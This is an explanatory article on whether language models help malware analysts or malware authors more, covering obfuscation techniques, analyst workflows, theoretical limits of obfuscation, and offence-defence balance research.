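# Does AI deobfuscation of malware favour defenders or attackers?

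## What is obfuscated malware, and how do analysts take it apart?

Malware is software that works against the person whose computer runs it, for example by stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom or handing control of the machine to someone else. Many malware writers obfuscate their code, which means they make it harder to read or analyse without changing what it does. Deobfuscation means recovering a readable program, or at least the facts an analyst needs. For decades this has required scarce experts and a lot of patience. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can now do some of this work, and they can also write code, including obfuscated code.

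### Why malware authors disguise their code

The most obvious reason to obfuscate malware is to evade antivirus software. Much of this software relies on signature detection, which recognises malware by known patterns, such as a distinctive run of bytes or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the whole file). If a malware author changes the bytes but not the behaviour, the old signatures may no longer match. Packing changes the bytes of the whole program. *Assessing LLMs in Malicious Code Deobfuscation of Real-world Malware Campaigns* (Patsakis, Casino and Lykousas, 2024) describes how a packer compresses a program and attaches a small stub of code that restores the original in memory when the program runs. Most modern packers also encrypt the program. Anyone who looks only at the file on disk sees the stub and a block of unreadable data.

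Obfuscation also delays analysis. Malware analysts have full control over the computer on which they examine a sample, so with enough time and money they always get through. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 571 papers, therefore describes the malware author's aim in economic terms: to hold off analysis until the malware has earned enough money or done enough damage. One analyst interviewed for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2021) said that malware often stays active for only hours, and for days at most. Delaying the defenders by a single working day may therefore be enough.

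Obfuscation also hides information inside the program, such as the addresses of the servers where malware fetches its next component and sends what it steals. Patsakis and colleagues studied Emotet, a criminal operation that spread through malicious Office documents. Each document carried a script with several download addresses, and investigators who want to dismantle the network need all of them. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists more than a hundred malware families, groups and campaigns that encode or encrypt parts of their files. They often hide only the text strings that would give a defender a lead.

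Obfuscation is much more common on some platforms than on others. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, found packing in 75% of the malicious files in one security vendor's data. Packing is rare on Apple's computers. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of a large macOS collection, identified 610 packed samples, or 1.36% of the malware. Among 92 malicious packages for the programming language Python, *One Detector Fits All* (2025) counted 40 that hid their code, all with Base64 or a similar encoding, which any programmer can reverse with a standard tool. At the other extreme, some protectors translate a program into a private instruction set that only a purpose-built interpreter can run. Because "obfuscated" covers both, a claim that a tool "handles obfuscated malware" means little unless it specifies which kind.

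### Legitimate software does the same

Companies obfuscate their software for legitimate reasons. De Sutter and colleagues mention vendors who want to keep cryptographic keys secret, stop people from removing copy protection, and prevent cheating in multiplayer games. BINSEC, a program-analysis research group, notes that malware authors use the same transformations as software publishers.

Obfuscation is widespread. Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store*, ran automatic classifiers over more than 500,000 Android apps and judged over 90% of the top 1,000 to be obfuscated. Developers obfuscated their apps to protect against piracy, counterfeit copies and theft of intellectual property. Much of this obfuscation is mild, since ProGuard, one of the two most popular tools, disguises code only by replacing meaningful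 names with meaningless ones.

Packing is therefore poor evidence of malice, at least on Windows. Aghakhani and colleagues found it in up to half of the benign files in their vendor's data. They also packed 613 harmless programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 with a commercial protector and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines. More than ten engines flagged 564 of them as malware. On macOS, packing may be a useful warning sign, since it turned up in only six of the undetected samples in *MALET & Katalina*.

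### One file, from inbox to detection rule

Suppose an employee receives an invoice by e-mail, notices that the attachment is really a Windows program, and forwards it to the security team.

Analysis starts with automatic triage, in which tools examine the file without running it (static analysis). They compute its hash, extract readable text, list the system functions it calls and compare the results with known malware. There are too many samples for analysts to examine each one by hand. VirusTotal was handling over 680,000 new samples a day when Aghakhani and colleagues wrote, some of them repacked copies of old malware, while most of the 21 professionals Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed for their 2021 study examined between five and twenty a week. Analysts therefore give variants of known families lower priority. Obfuscation can easily disrupt this sorting, because a repacked copy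 has a new hash and little readable text, so an old threat can pass for a new one.

Packing is easy to detect, though. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the packer used on a file with precision and recall above 99.99%, on packers it had seen before. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) argues that such a check is useful in practice because static engines cannot reliably judge a packed file, but an engine that detects the packing early can send the file on for unpacking or a test run.

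So the analyst runs the invoice in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records which processes the program starts, which files and settings it changes, and which servers it contacts. This is called dynamic analysis. Packing offers much less protection here, because the program must restore its own code before it can act. MITRE's *Encrypted/Encoded File* notes that encoded content may evade static signatures and then be revealed when the file runs. Seven of the analysts in the 2021 study unpack samples this way. One, who hates reversing the encryption by hand, said, "It's much easier to run it and let it decrypt itself."

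A sandbox shows only what happened during that run. If the program holds five server addresses and contacts one, the log contains only that one. Some malware checks whether it is inside a sandbox and, if so, hides its malicious behaviour, and some waits for a second component that never arrives. Sandbox checks are a separate technique from obfuscation, and experienced analysts seem to cope with them. In *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts about the hardest evasion they routinely face. Nine named obfuscation, more than named any other technique, and two named sandbox evasion.

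When the sandbox log is empty or incomplete, a person has to read the code, usually with a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code into approximate source code called pseudocode. Even legitimate software is hard to read in this form because compilation removes names, data types and much of the original structure, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of 246 papers on AI and the analysis of compiled programs. Obfuscation deliberately makes the code harder to follow. The malware's author may encrypt every string, scatter the program's steps to hide their order, or add code that does nothing. Reading the code then takes hours instead of minutes, and the decompiler's output may be misleading.

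Analysts look for ways to avoid this reading. Eight of the 24 experts described the same shortcut. They find the routine that decodes the hidden data, let the program run just past it under a debugger, and copy the decoded result out of memory, so they never have to work out the decoding method. In a 2024 review of 45 papers on evasion countermeasures, Yong Wong and colleagues found that 19 dealt with obfuscation, and they asked why so little of that work had reached practice.

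These steps rarely happen in a fixed order. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and Micinski (2019) watched 16 reverse engineers, who mostly read code before running it. Most of the malware analysts in the 2021 study began with a sandbox run or a quick static look and read the code closely only when they had to. *SoK* describes a loop in which analysts run the malware to expose its unpacked code, then return to static analysis to examine that code.

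The analysis produces indicators of compromise, such as a hash, a server address or the name of a file the malware creates, which reveal an infection and help to block others. The team uses these to write detection rules. How long a rule lasts depends on what it describes. Patsakis and colleagues point out that existing rules and unpacking tools stop working when malware authors change their code mid-campaign. Blocking a server address still works however often the malware is repacked, until the operator moves to a new server. Rules about behaviour tend to last longer still and to catch more than one sample.

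### Three goals that are easy to confuse

The team could have stopped at several points, depending on what it wanted. The easiest goal is deciding whether the file is malicious, which may require no deobfuscation. Behavioural detection recognises malware by what it does when it runs. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software does this on the computers people use, monitoring activity and blocking it if necessary. A program that suddenly encrypts every document in a folder looks like ransomware however its code is written. Unpacking can also raise an alarm. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), the catalogue's entry on packing, suggests watching for unusual memory allocation followed by the execution of newly written code.

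Extracting indicators is more demanding because the analyst needs particular facts and, for a takedown, a complete list of them. Patsakis and colleagues state this as their goal. They assume that the defender already knows the file is malicious and ask how to extract the hidden addresses. A few decoded strings may be enough, even if the rest of the program remains unreadable.

Recovering the whole program is the most ambitious goal but, judging by the interviews, not the usual one. Some clients want to know everything a sample can do, such as logging keystrokes or taking screenshots, including functions that never ran in the sandbox. But of the 20 analysts whom Yong Wong and colleagues could classify in 2021, 12 worked mainly from traces that malware leaves on a computer or network. Seven went further and studied the tactics behind whole campaigns, and one used only hashes and addresses.

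This distinction matters for judging AI tools, because a model that turns tangled code into clean source meets the third goal without necessarily reducing the number of infected computers. Malware whose obfuscation defeats every model may also still trigger an EDR alarm when it first reaches a computer.

### Where language models come in

Analysts first used language models to explain code. They copied a puzzling function into a chat window and asked what it did, and developers soon built plug-ins that let them query GPT from inside IDA and Ghidra, the two best-known analysis tools. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security*, a survey by Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2025), describes models that summarise disassembled malware in plain language. The analyst still chose the function, checked the answer and decided what to do next. Patsakis and colleagues tested short scripts because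 a whole packed program exceeded the input limits of the models available in 2024.

More recent systems work as agents, meaning models that plan a series of steps and use software tools to carry them out. An agent can do much of what the human analyst did with the invoice. It can open a suspicious file in a decompiler, follow calls from one function to the next, write and run a short script to decode the strings, and try again if the output is gibberish.

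Analysts call restoring deliberately protected code their hardest task, but none of the 246 papers that *SoK* surveys is mainly about it. By comparison, 41 are mainly about detecting malware and 37 about assigning it to families. The survey covers only compiled programs, so it leaves out work on scripts and source code, where researchers have tested deobfuscation directly.

### Who is the attacker?

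The word "attacker" can be confusing in these sources. Research on software protection grew up around companies that defend their products, so there it means the person who takes a program apart. This is usually called a man-at-the-end attack, because the adversary controls the machine on which the software runs. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) uses the term this way. De Sutter and colleagues also apply it to malware, so the antivirus analyst is the attacker and the criminal is the one under attack.

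Because the roles are reversed, a software-protection paper's finding that language models help attackers would, if it carries over to malware, be good news for the people who fight it. From here on, "attacker" means the malware's author or operator, and "defender" means those who analyse and stop it.

De Sutter and colleagues also found that only seven of their 571 papers both introduced a technique and tested how the other side might respond. Most published results therefore don't show how well a technique works once the other side adapts to it. Attackers and defenders can both use language models, so the question is whether these models help defenders see through disguised malware more than they help attackers disguise it.

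## How are obfuscating transformations classified, and can any be unbreakable?

The standard vocabulary for obfuscation comes from *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, a 1997 technical report by Collberg, Thomborson and Low at the University of Auckland. They were concerned with Java programs, which are unusually easy to decompile, and with small companies that feared a rival would steal their algorithms. In their running example, Alice sells a program and Bob tries to reverse-engineer it. For malware, Alice is the attacker and Bob is the analyst.

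Collberg and colleagues call a transformation obfuscating if the user notices no change in what the program does. The new version may be slower or larger, and it may create files or send messages that the original did not, as long as the user doesn't experience them. A sandbox would log those files and messages, so a transformation that meets this definition can still give an analyst more to examine.

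### Four kinds of transformation, four measures

Layout transformations remove what only a human reader needs, such as comments, indentation and meaningful names. Data transformations change how a program stores its values. An obfuscator might split one variable into two, or replace a piece of text with a routine that generates it. Control transformations disguise the order in which a program's steps run, for example by breaking up procedures, merging unrelated ones or adding code that never runs.

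Preventive transformations target deobfuscation tools rather than human readers. For example, the program HoseMocha inserted extra instructions after every return statement in a Java program. These did not change how the program ran, but they crashed the Mocha decompiler.

The 1997 report rates each transformation on potency, resilience and cost. Potency is how much harder the code becomes for a person to understand. Nobody can measure confusion directly, so the authors borrowed complexity measures from software engineering, where programmers normally try to keep the numbers low. If E(P) is the complexity of the original program and E(P′) that of the transformed one, then

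potency = E(P′) / E(P) − 1

and a transformation is potent if the result is above zero. E can be the program's length, the number of conditions it tests, the depth of its nesting or one of several other counts. The authors deliberately left the choice open, and in their own ratings they used only "low", "medium" and "high".

Resilience is how well a transformation resists an automatic deobfuscator. It combines the effort a programmer needs to build such a tool with the time and memory the tool needs to run. The scale runs from trivial through weak, strong and full to one-way. A one-way transformation, such as removing comments, destroys information, so nobody can reconstruct the original.

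Cost is the extra time or memory the obfuscated program needs. A transformation is free if this extra is constant, cheap if it grows in proportion to the size of the task, costly if it grows as a higher power of that size, and dear if it grows exponentially.

Collberg, Thomborson and Low added stealth a year later in *Manufacturing Cheap, Resilient, and Stealthy Opaque Constructs* (1998), defining it as how well the new code blends in with the old. A test of whether a very large number is prime might defeat an automatic tool, but in most programs it would stick out "like a sore thumb". Stealth therefore depends on the surrounding program. Packed malware does badly on this measure because packing is easy to detect.

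### A worked example

Here is a harmless function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n.

```
function sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    i = 1
    while i <= n:
        total = total + i
        i = i + 1
    return total
```

A layout transformation replaces the names `sum_to`, `n`, `total` and `i` with `f`, `a`, `b` and `c`. A control transformation can then add a branch whose condition always gives the same result. Collberg and colleagues call such a condition an opaque predicate, because its result is known during obfuscation but has to be worked out during deobfuscation. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is always even and the `else` branch below never runs.

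```
function f(a):
    b = 0
    c = 1
    while c <= a:
        if c * (c + 1) % 2 == 0:
            b = b + c
        else:
            b = b - c
        c = c + 1
    return b
```

Control-flow flattening goes further by cutting the function into pieces and putting them all at the same level inside one loop. An extra variable, here `s`, records which piece runs next. The code no longer has the original loop's structure.

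```
function f(a):
    b = 0
    c = 1
    s = 1
    while s != 0:
        if s == 1:
            if c <= a: s = 2
            else: s = 0
        else if s == 2:
            if c * (c + 1) % 2 == 0: s = 3
            else: s = 4
        else if s == 3:
            b = b + c
            s = 5
        else if s == 4:
            b = b - c
            s = 5
        else:
            c = c + 1
            s = 1
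    return b
```

To compute potency, take McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, which for a function this simple equals the number of conditions plus one.

| Version | Conditions | Complexity | Potency against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | – |
| Renamed | 1 | 2 | 2/2 − 1 = 0 |
| With the fixed branch | 2 | 3 | 3/2 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Flattened | 7 | 8 | 8/2 − 1 = 3 |

Renaming adds nothing to the score under the formula, although the 1997 report rates it as medium potency because names are so informative to a reader. The score also depends on which measure is used. By line count, the final version has a potency of 2, because it has 21 lines and the original has 7. Collberg and colleagues accepted that any such measure would be vague, and noticed that theirs sometimes scored a confusing change to a data structure as a simplification.

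Resilience is low throughout. The original names cannot be recovered, but a reader who understands the function can choose equally good ones. A tool can delete the fixed branch once it proves that the product is always even, and the authors thought the theorem provers of 1997 could easily handle a very similar condition. The variable `s` takes only values that appear in the code, so a tool can trace them and reconstruct the loop. The cost is also low, because each iteration needs only a few more steps and the extra work grows in proportion to n.

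An analyst may not need to read the code. Running the function on 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 1, 3, 6 and 10, which is enough for many people to guess what it does.

### Virtualisation and mixed Boolean-arithmetic

Real protectors use much stronger transformations than these, such as virtualisation, which translates code into a private instruction set with its own interpreter. An analyst who opens the file in a decompiler sees the interpreter, not the program it is running. The 1997 report calls this table interpretation and rates it as high in potency, strong in resilience and costly. Each layer of interpretation usually makes the code about ten times slower, so the report recommends it only for small or especially sensitive sections.

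Even virtualised code can be open to analysis. *Protecting Software through Obfuscation* (Schrittwieser, Katzenbeisser et al., 2016), a survey of how obfuscation fares against code analysis, describes a static method that Johannes Kinder published in 2012. The method tracks the position in both the translated program and the interpreter. This made it as precise as an analysis of unprotected code, though Kinder tried it only on a toy example.

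Mixed Boolean-arithmetic hides a single calculation by replacing a simple expression with a long, equivalent one that mixes ordinary arithmetic with bit-by-bit logic. Polzin writes in *Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic (Part 4)* that how hard this is to undo depends on what the analyst wants, partly because a "simplified" expression is hard to define. For the non-linear forms, Polzin knows of no better approach than trying to reverse the techniques that produce them.

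### Why resilience does not last

A resilience rating such as "strong" depends on both the transformation and the best available deobfuscator. Half of the resilience measure is the effort needed to build a deobfuscator, which someone has to build only once. The first person to defeat a new transformation may need months, but if they publish their tool, everyone else needs only the time it takes to run, and every program protected by that transformation immediately becomes easier to read.

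New mathematics can have the same effect. Collberg and colleagues suggested basing opaque predicates on unproved conjectures, such as the Collatz conjecture. According to this conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. People had checked this up to 700 billion when their report came out, so a program could safely wait for such a loop to finish, but a tool that required proof could not establish that the code after the loop would ever run. A proof of the conjecture would remove that uncertainty for every program that used the trick, though an analyst who is short of time can simply assume the conjecture is true.

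The Auckland authors compared obfuscation with encryption, which also protects a secret only until someone has the means to break it. They found this acceptable if a company released new versions faster than the deobfuscators caught up, because the old version would no longer be of interest by the time someone could read it. This reasoning fits malware that stays active for only hours or days better than it fits most commercial software.

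De Sutter and colleagues found broad agreement that obfuscation should be judged by its potency, resilience, stealth and cost, but no generally accepted way to define or measure any of these except cost. A vendor's claim of "strong" obfuscation therefore has no fixed meaning, and even an honest rating can become outdated.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

People often cite three results from theoretical computer science on whether either side could escape this race for good, but each proves less than they tend to assume.

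The oldest impossibility result is about detection. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no detector can perfectly identify programs that infect other programs. If one existed, an adversary could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector calls it clean. The detector would be wrong either way. By a similar argument, no procedure can always tell whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, concluded that detection is undecidable both before a program runs and while it is running, which means that no method gives the right answer in every case.

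Cohen's theorem rules out only a detector that never makes a mistake on any program. Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus there is a scheme that can catch it, and that for any particular scheme there is a virus that can evade it. He was also willing to accept false alarms and missed viruses in exchange for catching a large number, and antivirus software makes the same trade-off. The theorem has little to do with obfuscation, because the self-contradicting program in the argument could be readable, so it gives no reason to think that deobfuscation is hopeless.

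The best-known result about obfuscation itself is also negative, this time for the person hiding the code. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, proves that no obfuscator can turn every program into a "virtual black box". This would be the ideal protection, because having the obfuscated code would be no more useful than being able to choose the program's inputs and see its outputs.

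The proof relies on the fact that anyone who has a program's code can use that code as an input. A program can be written to reveal a secret only when its input is another program that behaves exactly as it does. Anyone who holds the code, however scrambled, can get the secret by feeding the program to itself, while someone who can only send queries has no such program to send. Barak and colleagues built a family of programs on this idea. Anyone with a working version of one of these programs can quickly reconstruct its source code, but someone with only query access cannot learn even one particular bit of it. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or is allowed occasional mistakes. The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

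So no malware author will ever have a tool that turns every program into a black box. But the authors call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and the theorem doesn't help an analyst with ordinary malware, which wasn't designed to be impossible to obfuscate. It also doesn't rule out strong protection for some useful class of programs. Schrittwieser and colleagues mention positive results for point functions, which respond to a single special input, as a password check does. They add that the theory reveals little about how well obfuscation works in practice.

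*Deobfuscation is in NP* (Appel, 2002) puts an upper limit on how hard deobfuscation can be. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, even if finding one might take far too long. Appel assumes that the obfuscation algorithm is public and only a key is secret, as in modern cryptography. He also assumes that the algorithm runs reasonably fast and that neither the key nor the obfuscated program is vastly larger than the source program. Under those conditions, a deobfuscator can guess a source program and a key, run the obfuscator on them, and check whether the output matches the program in hand. Every step except finding the right guess is quick.

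Guessing is the whole difficulty, and Appel acknowledges that an upper limit of this kind is weak and doesn't immediately lead to a useful tool. He argues that deobfuscation is still easier than the many questions about programs that are undecidable. He also doubted Collberg's hope that obfuscation could take little computation and deobfuscation an exponential amount. Hiding a hard problem inside a program doesn't show that recovering the program is equally hard, since an analyst may find a way around the problem.

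Appel defends the assumption that the algorithm is public by arguing that secrets leak. That seems right for a widely sold packer. The assumption fits less well when a malware author has written a private tool for one campaign, at least until defenders have seen enough samples to work out how it operates.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker goals that their proof doesn't rule out. The one that caught on, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, a program can sum the numbers from 1 to n with a loop or with the formula n(n + 1)/2. If the shorter program were padded to the length of the longer one before obfuscation, no efficient test could tell which of the two the author had written.

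Indistinguishability obfuscation is possible in principle, given unlimited time. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes an obfuscator that goes through all circuits of the right size in alphabetical order and outputs the first that computes the required function. It would turn equivalent programs into the same circuit, so nobody could tell which program it started from. Doing this efficiently is harder, and researchers published the first general candidate in 2013. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Schneier (2020) welcomed a later construction as an amazing theoretical result because its assumptions "make real-world sense", though he thought the press coverage breathless.

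Provably secure obfuscation was still far from usable in 2026. In the post *Obfuscation* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin likens everyday code-shuffling to a Caesar cipher, which people regularly break, and contrasts it with the decades of work on provable methods. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), he estimates that the mainstream provable constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer design called diamond iO is vastly faster but still infeasible, and it depends on less tested assumptions.

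The third approach, local mixing, looks more like what malware authors already do. It adds junk to a circuit, shuffles it and repeatedly swaps small parts for equivalent ones. No proof links its security to a well-studied mathematical problem, and Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, calls it "a wild and risky bet". Hash functions became trustworthy through decades of attack and repair, and the designers of local mixing hope AI can shorten that process to a few years.

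Other recent work doesn't change this picture much, and the theorems of Cohen, Barak and Appel still hold. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidate obfuscation schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, including one from 2025 that relies on a new hardness assumption. Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026), in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, found an obstacle to basing such obfuscation on standard assumptions, but only for programs that run on quantum computers and only for a restricted class of proofs.

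Provable obfuscation would also be only as safe as the mathematical problems it relies on. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that more than 300 mathematical results from an OpenAI model had alarmed some of the world's leading cryptographers. They are concerned about encryption in general, but obfuscation that relies on less tested assumptions is, if anything, at greater risk.

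Even if such obfuscation became practical, behavioural detection would still work. The malware's author could hope to hide only how the program works and what it would do in circumstances the analyst never tries.

### The arms race before language models

The contest has gone on since the 1980s without such guarantees. Schrittwieser and colleagues begin their history with Brain, a 1986 virus that intercepted attempts to read its code and returned innocent data. By the early 1990s, malware authors were using polymorphic engines, which evaded signature detection by making each copy of a program look different.

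Analysts responded by building tools, many based on ideas already in the 1997 report. A pattern matcher searches for the tricks that known obfuscators use. A program slicer extracts only the statements that could have affected a chosen value, wherever the obfuscator has scattered them. Another method runs the program many times and flags any condition that always gives the same result, since it may be an opaque predicate. Deleting such a condition isn't safe, though, because a legitimate leap-year test may also give the same result every time over a few hundred runs.

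Symbolic execution can often determine whether a branch can ever run. The tool runs the program with symbols in place of actual values and collects the conditions that lead down each path. It then uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to check whether any input could take that path. For the flattened sum, the solver would look for a whole number `c` that makes `c * (c + 1)` odd. It would find none, so the tool could remove the dead branch.

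In *Deobfuscation*, a talk to malware researchers, Bardin, David and Marion (2017) explained that such methods suit the problem because obfuscation changes how a program looks but has to preserve what it means. A tool that reasons about meaning can therefore ignore much of the obfuscation. They also warned that these methods need a lot of adaptation before they are robust and efficient enough for malware. Loops can create endless paths and some conditions are too hard for any solver, and an obfuscator can try to produce more of both.

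Program synthesis works out what obfuscated code does from its behaviour, without reading the code. The tool feeds inputs to the code, records the outputs, and searches for a short expression that gives the same results, much as a person might see 1, 3, 6, 10 and guess n(n + 1)/2. The difficulty depends on how complicated the underlying function is, not how tangled the code is, so the approach suits mixed Boolean-arithmetic, where a long expression may stand for a single addition. However, matching a sample of outputs doesn't prove that two expressions are equivalent, and a function that is complicated to begin with has no short expression to find.

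Blazytko and Contag (2018) presented an attack of this kind in *Breaking State-of-the-Art Binary Code Obfuscation*. On a slide describing the aim of obfuscation, they crossed out "prevent" and replaced it with "complicate". They also quoted a developer of the 2007 game BioShock on its copy protection: "We achieved our goals. We were uncracked for 13 whole days."

The 2016 survey by Schrittwieser and colleagues is the fullest attempt to assess how obfuscation as a whole holds up against program analysis. They considered four kinds of analysis: pattern matching, automated static analysis, automated dynamic analysis, and analysis by a skilled person using any tools they liked. They paired these with four goals, from locating a piece of hidden data to understanding the entire program, and dropped two pairings that made no sense. For each of the remaining 14, they assessed whether each class of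 obfuscation defeats the analysis, makes it take much more effort, or barely hinders it. They used their own judgement where they found no published test, and they left out combinations of obfuscation techniques, although commercial protectors usually apply several at once.

They concluded that the answer depends on the analyst's goal and resources. They explain obfuscation's lasting popularity with malware authors by noting that even basic obfuscation hinders quick static analysis, and that antivirus companies receive too many samples each day to do much else. Slower methods defeat many of the same obfuscations, especially when a person directs them.

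That largely explains why neither side won outright. Attackers needed only to get past the quick checks for a while, and defenders with enough time could usually read the samples they cared about most. An advance on either side seldom lasted. Analysts could in theory build a tool to break any given scheme, but, as Schrittwieser and colleagues note, a small modification could make the scheme harder to break again. Attackers were also limited because heavy obfuscation slows a program and can make it conspicuous.

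The survey ranks human reverse engineering as the most capable form of analysis, because a person can solve problems creatively and switch techniques when one stops working, but it was also the form defenders had least of.

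## What does it mean for obfuscation to favour attackers or defenders?

Language models that take over some of this work will save defenders money, but they may save attackers money too, so defenders' savings alone don't show who gains. Researchers usually compare the two sides using the offence-defence balance, which measures how much one side must spend to offset a given amount of spending by the other.

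### An idea from the study of war

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea in 1978 to help explain why countries that only want to be left alone still end up in arms races. Every country has reason to fear its neighbours if attacking is easier than defending, but all can be secure at once if defending is easier. Jervis asked first whether a country must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and second whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. The second question hardly arises for malware, because the attacker always moves first.

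According to Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), most later work kept only the question about spending. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Sean Lynn-Jones had proposed a similar ratio three years earlier. If an invader needs $3 million to defeat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

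Garfinkel and Dafoe objected that a single fixed ratio assumes $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million, which may be false. They also noted that both definitions treat an attack as a complete success or a complete failure. Their own version starts from a function F(A, D), the degree of success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. For a chosen level of success S*, the balance is

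R = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

and a larger R means an easier attack. To apply this to malware, someone might set S* at a thousand infected computers and ask how little an attacker could spend to reach it against a defence of a given cost.

### Skills, goals and particular opponents

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) argues that the common belief that attackers have the advantage in computer security is based on neither a clear concept nor real measurement. Slayton compares attackers' benefits minus their costs with defenders' benefits minus their costs, and argues that both sides' costs depend heavily on how well an organisation manages complicated technology. On this view, attackers appear to have an advantage mainly because their goals are simpler and many defenders are badly run.

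Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the programme by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence about how the plant worked, much of which wasn't stored on any computer. But the programme was worth far more to both sides than either spent, so the attack may have made sense even if it cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, the longer article behind the brief, Slayton therefore insists that any measurement include an operation's value as well as its cost.

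Slayton concludes that a balance between attack and defence exists only for a specific operation, with specific goals, between specific opponents, and this applies to obfuscation too. A criminal gang may need to keep analysts from understanding its malware for two days, while a spy agency may want to remain inside one ministry for two years. A security company with its own malware laboratory can use a deobfuscation tool that would be useless to a hospital with one overworked technician.

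*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar point about what it calls trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software and have too few security staff. Predictions that AI will let defenders secure all their software may hold for some well-equipped companies, but they don't hold for most. Deobfuscation should be easier to share than many other defences, though. If the hospital keeps its antivirus software up to date, the supplier can read malware on its behalf and send it the resulting detection rules.

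### What happens when both sides invest more

AI tools that improve both attack and defence act much like extra investment by both sides. It's tempting to assume that equal increases cancel out, but Garfinkel and Dafoe show that they may not. Their model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a system contains N flaws, both sides search at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days is the number the attacker finds, multiplied by the share the defender has missed:

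E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If a system has ten flaws and each side invests two units, the attacker can expect 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 zero-days. This rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten, because the defender has found every flaw. Growing investment by both sides therefore favours the attacker at first, because the defender's coverage has gaps, and favours the defender later, once few gaps remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where a small army leaves gaps along a long border that a larger army can fill.

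The result doesn't apply directly to obfuscation, because the number of flaws in the model is fixed, whereas a malware author can produce new variants indefinitely. An obfuscation technique would be a closer equivalent to a flaw, since a tool that can undo one technique can read many variants that use it. Even then, defenders would reach the end of the curve that favours them only if they learned techniques faster than attackers invented them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run forecast depends on a similar condition, that defenders find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

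They also found that defenders do better when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. Defenders could benefit similarly if attackers' models mostly produced disguises that defenders' models already recognised. But attackers could also benefit, because an attacker with access to the defender's model can check a disguise against it before releasing the malware.

### Can anyone measure it?

Recent work on AI has mostly stopped trying to name a winner. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, considered how AI might change each one, and found no single answer. In a shorter policy report, *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) asks what would happen if AI made every cyber activity much cheaper. Defenders might gain because they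 currently spend much more, or attackers might use the savings to attack more often.

Lohn lists reverse engineering among the slow tasks that AI could speed up for both sides. He sees some advantages for defenders, who can run powerful models on large servers, while an attacker inside someone else's network may have to use a small model to avoid detection. That helps less against obfuscation, since a malware author can disguise the code on any hardware before the attack begins. Lohn also warns that defenders need reliability more than attackers do. A malware author can discard a failed variant, but a defender who misreads a program may block software that a business depends on.

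Forecasters disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that AI had historically helped defenders but that more autonomous systems could shift the advantage to attackers. A year later, IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* was more pessimistic, arguing that attackers have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer barriers. An article in Lawfare predicts that AI will make the least difference where states attack large, well-funded organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats how to steer the balance towards safety as an open question. All of these sources concern cyber operations or AI risks in general, so they offer little evidence about obfuscated code.

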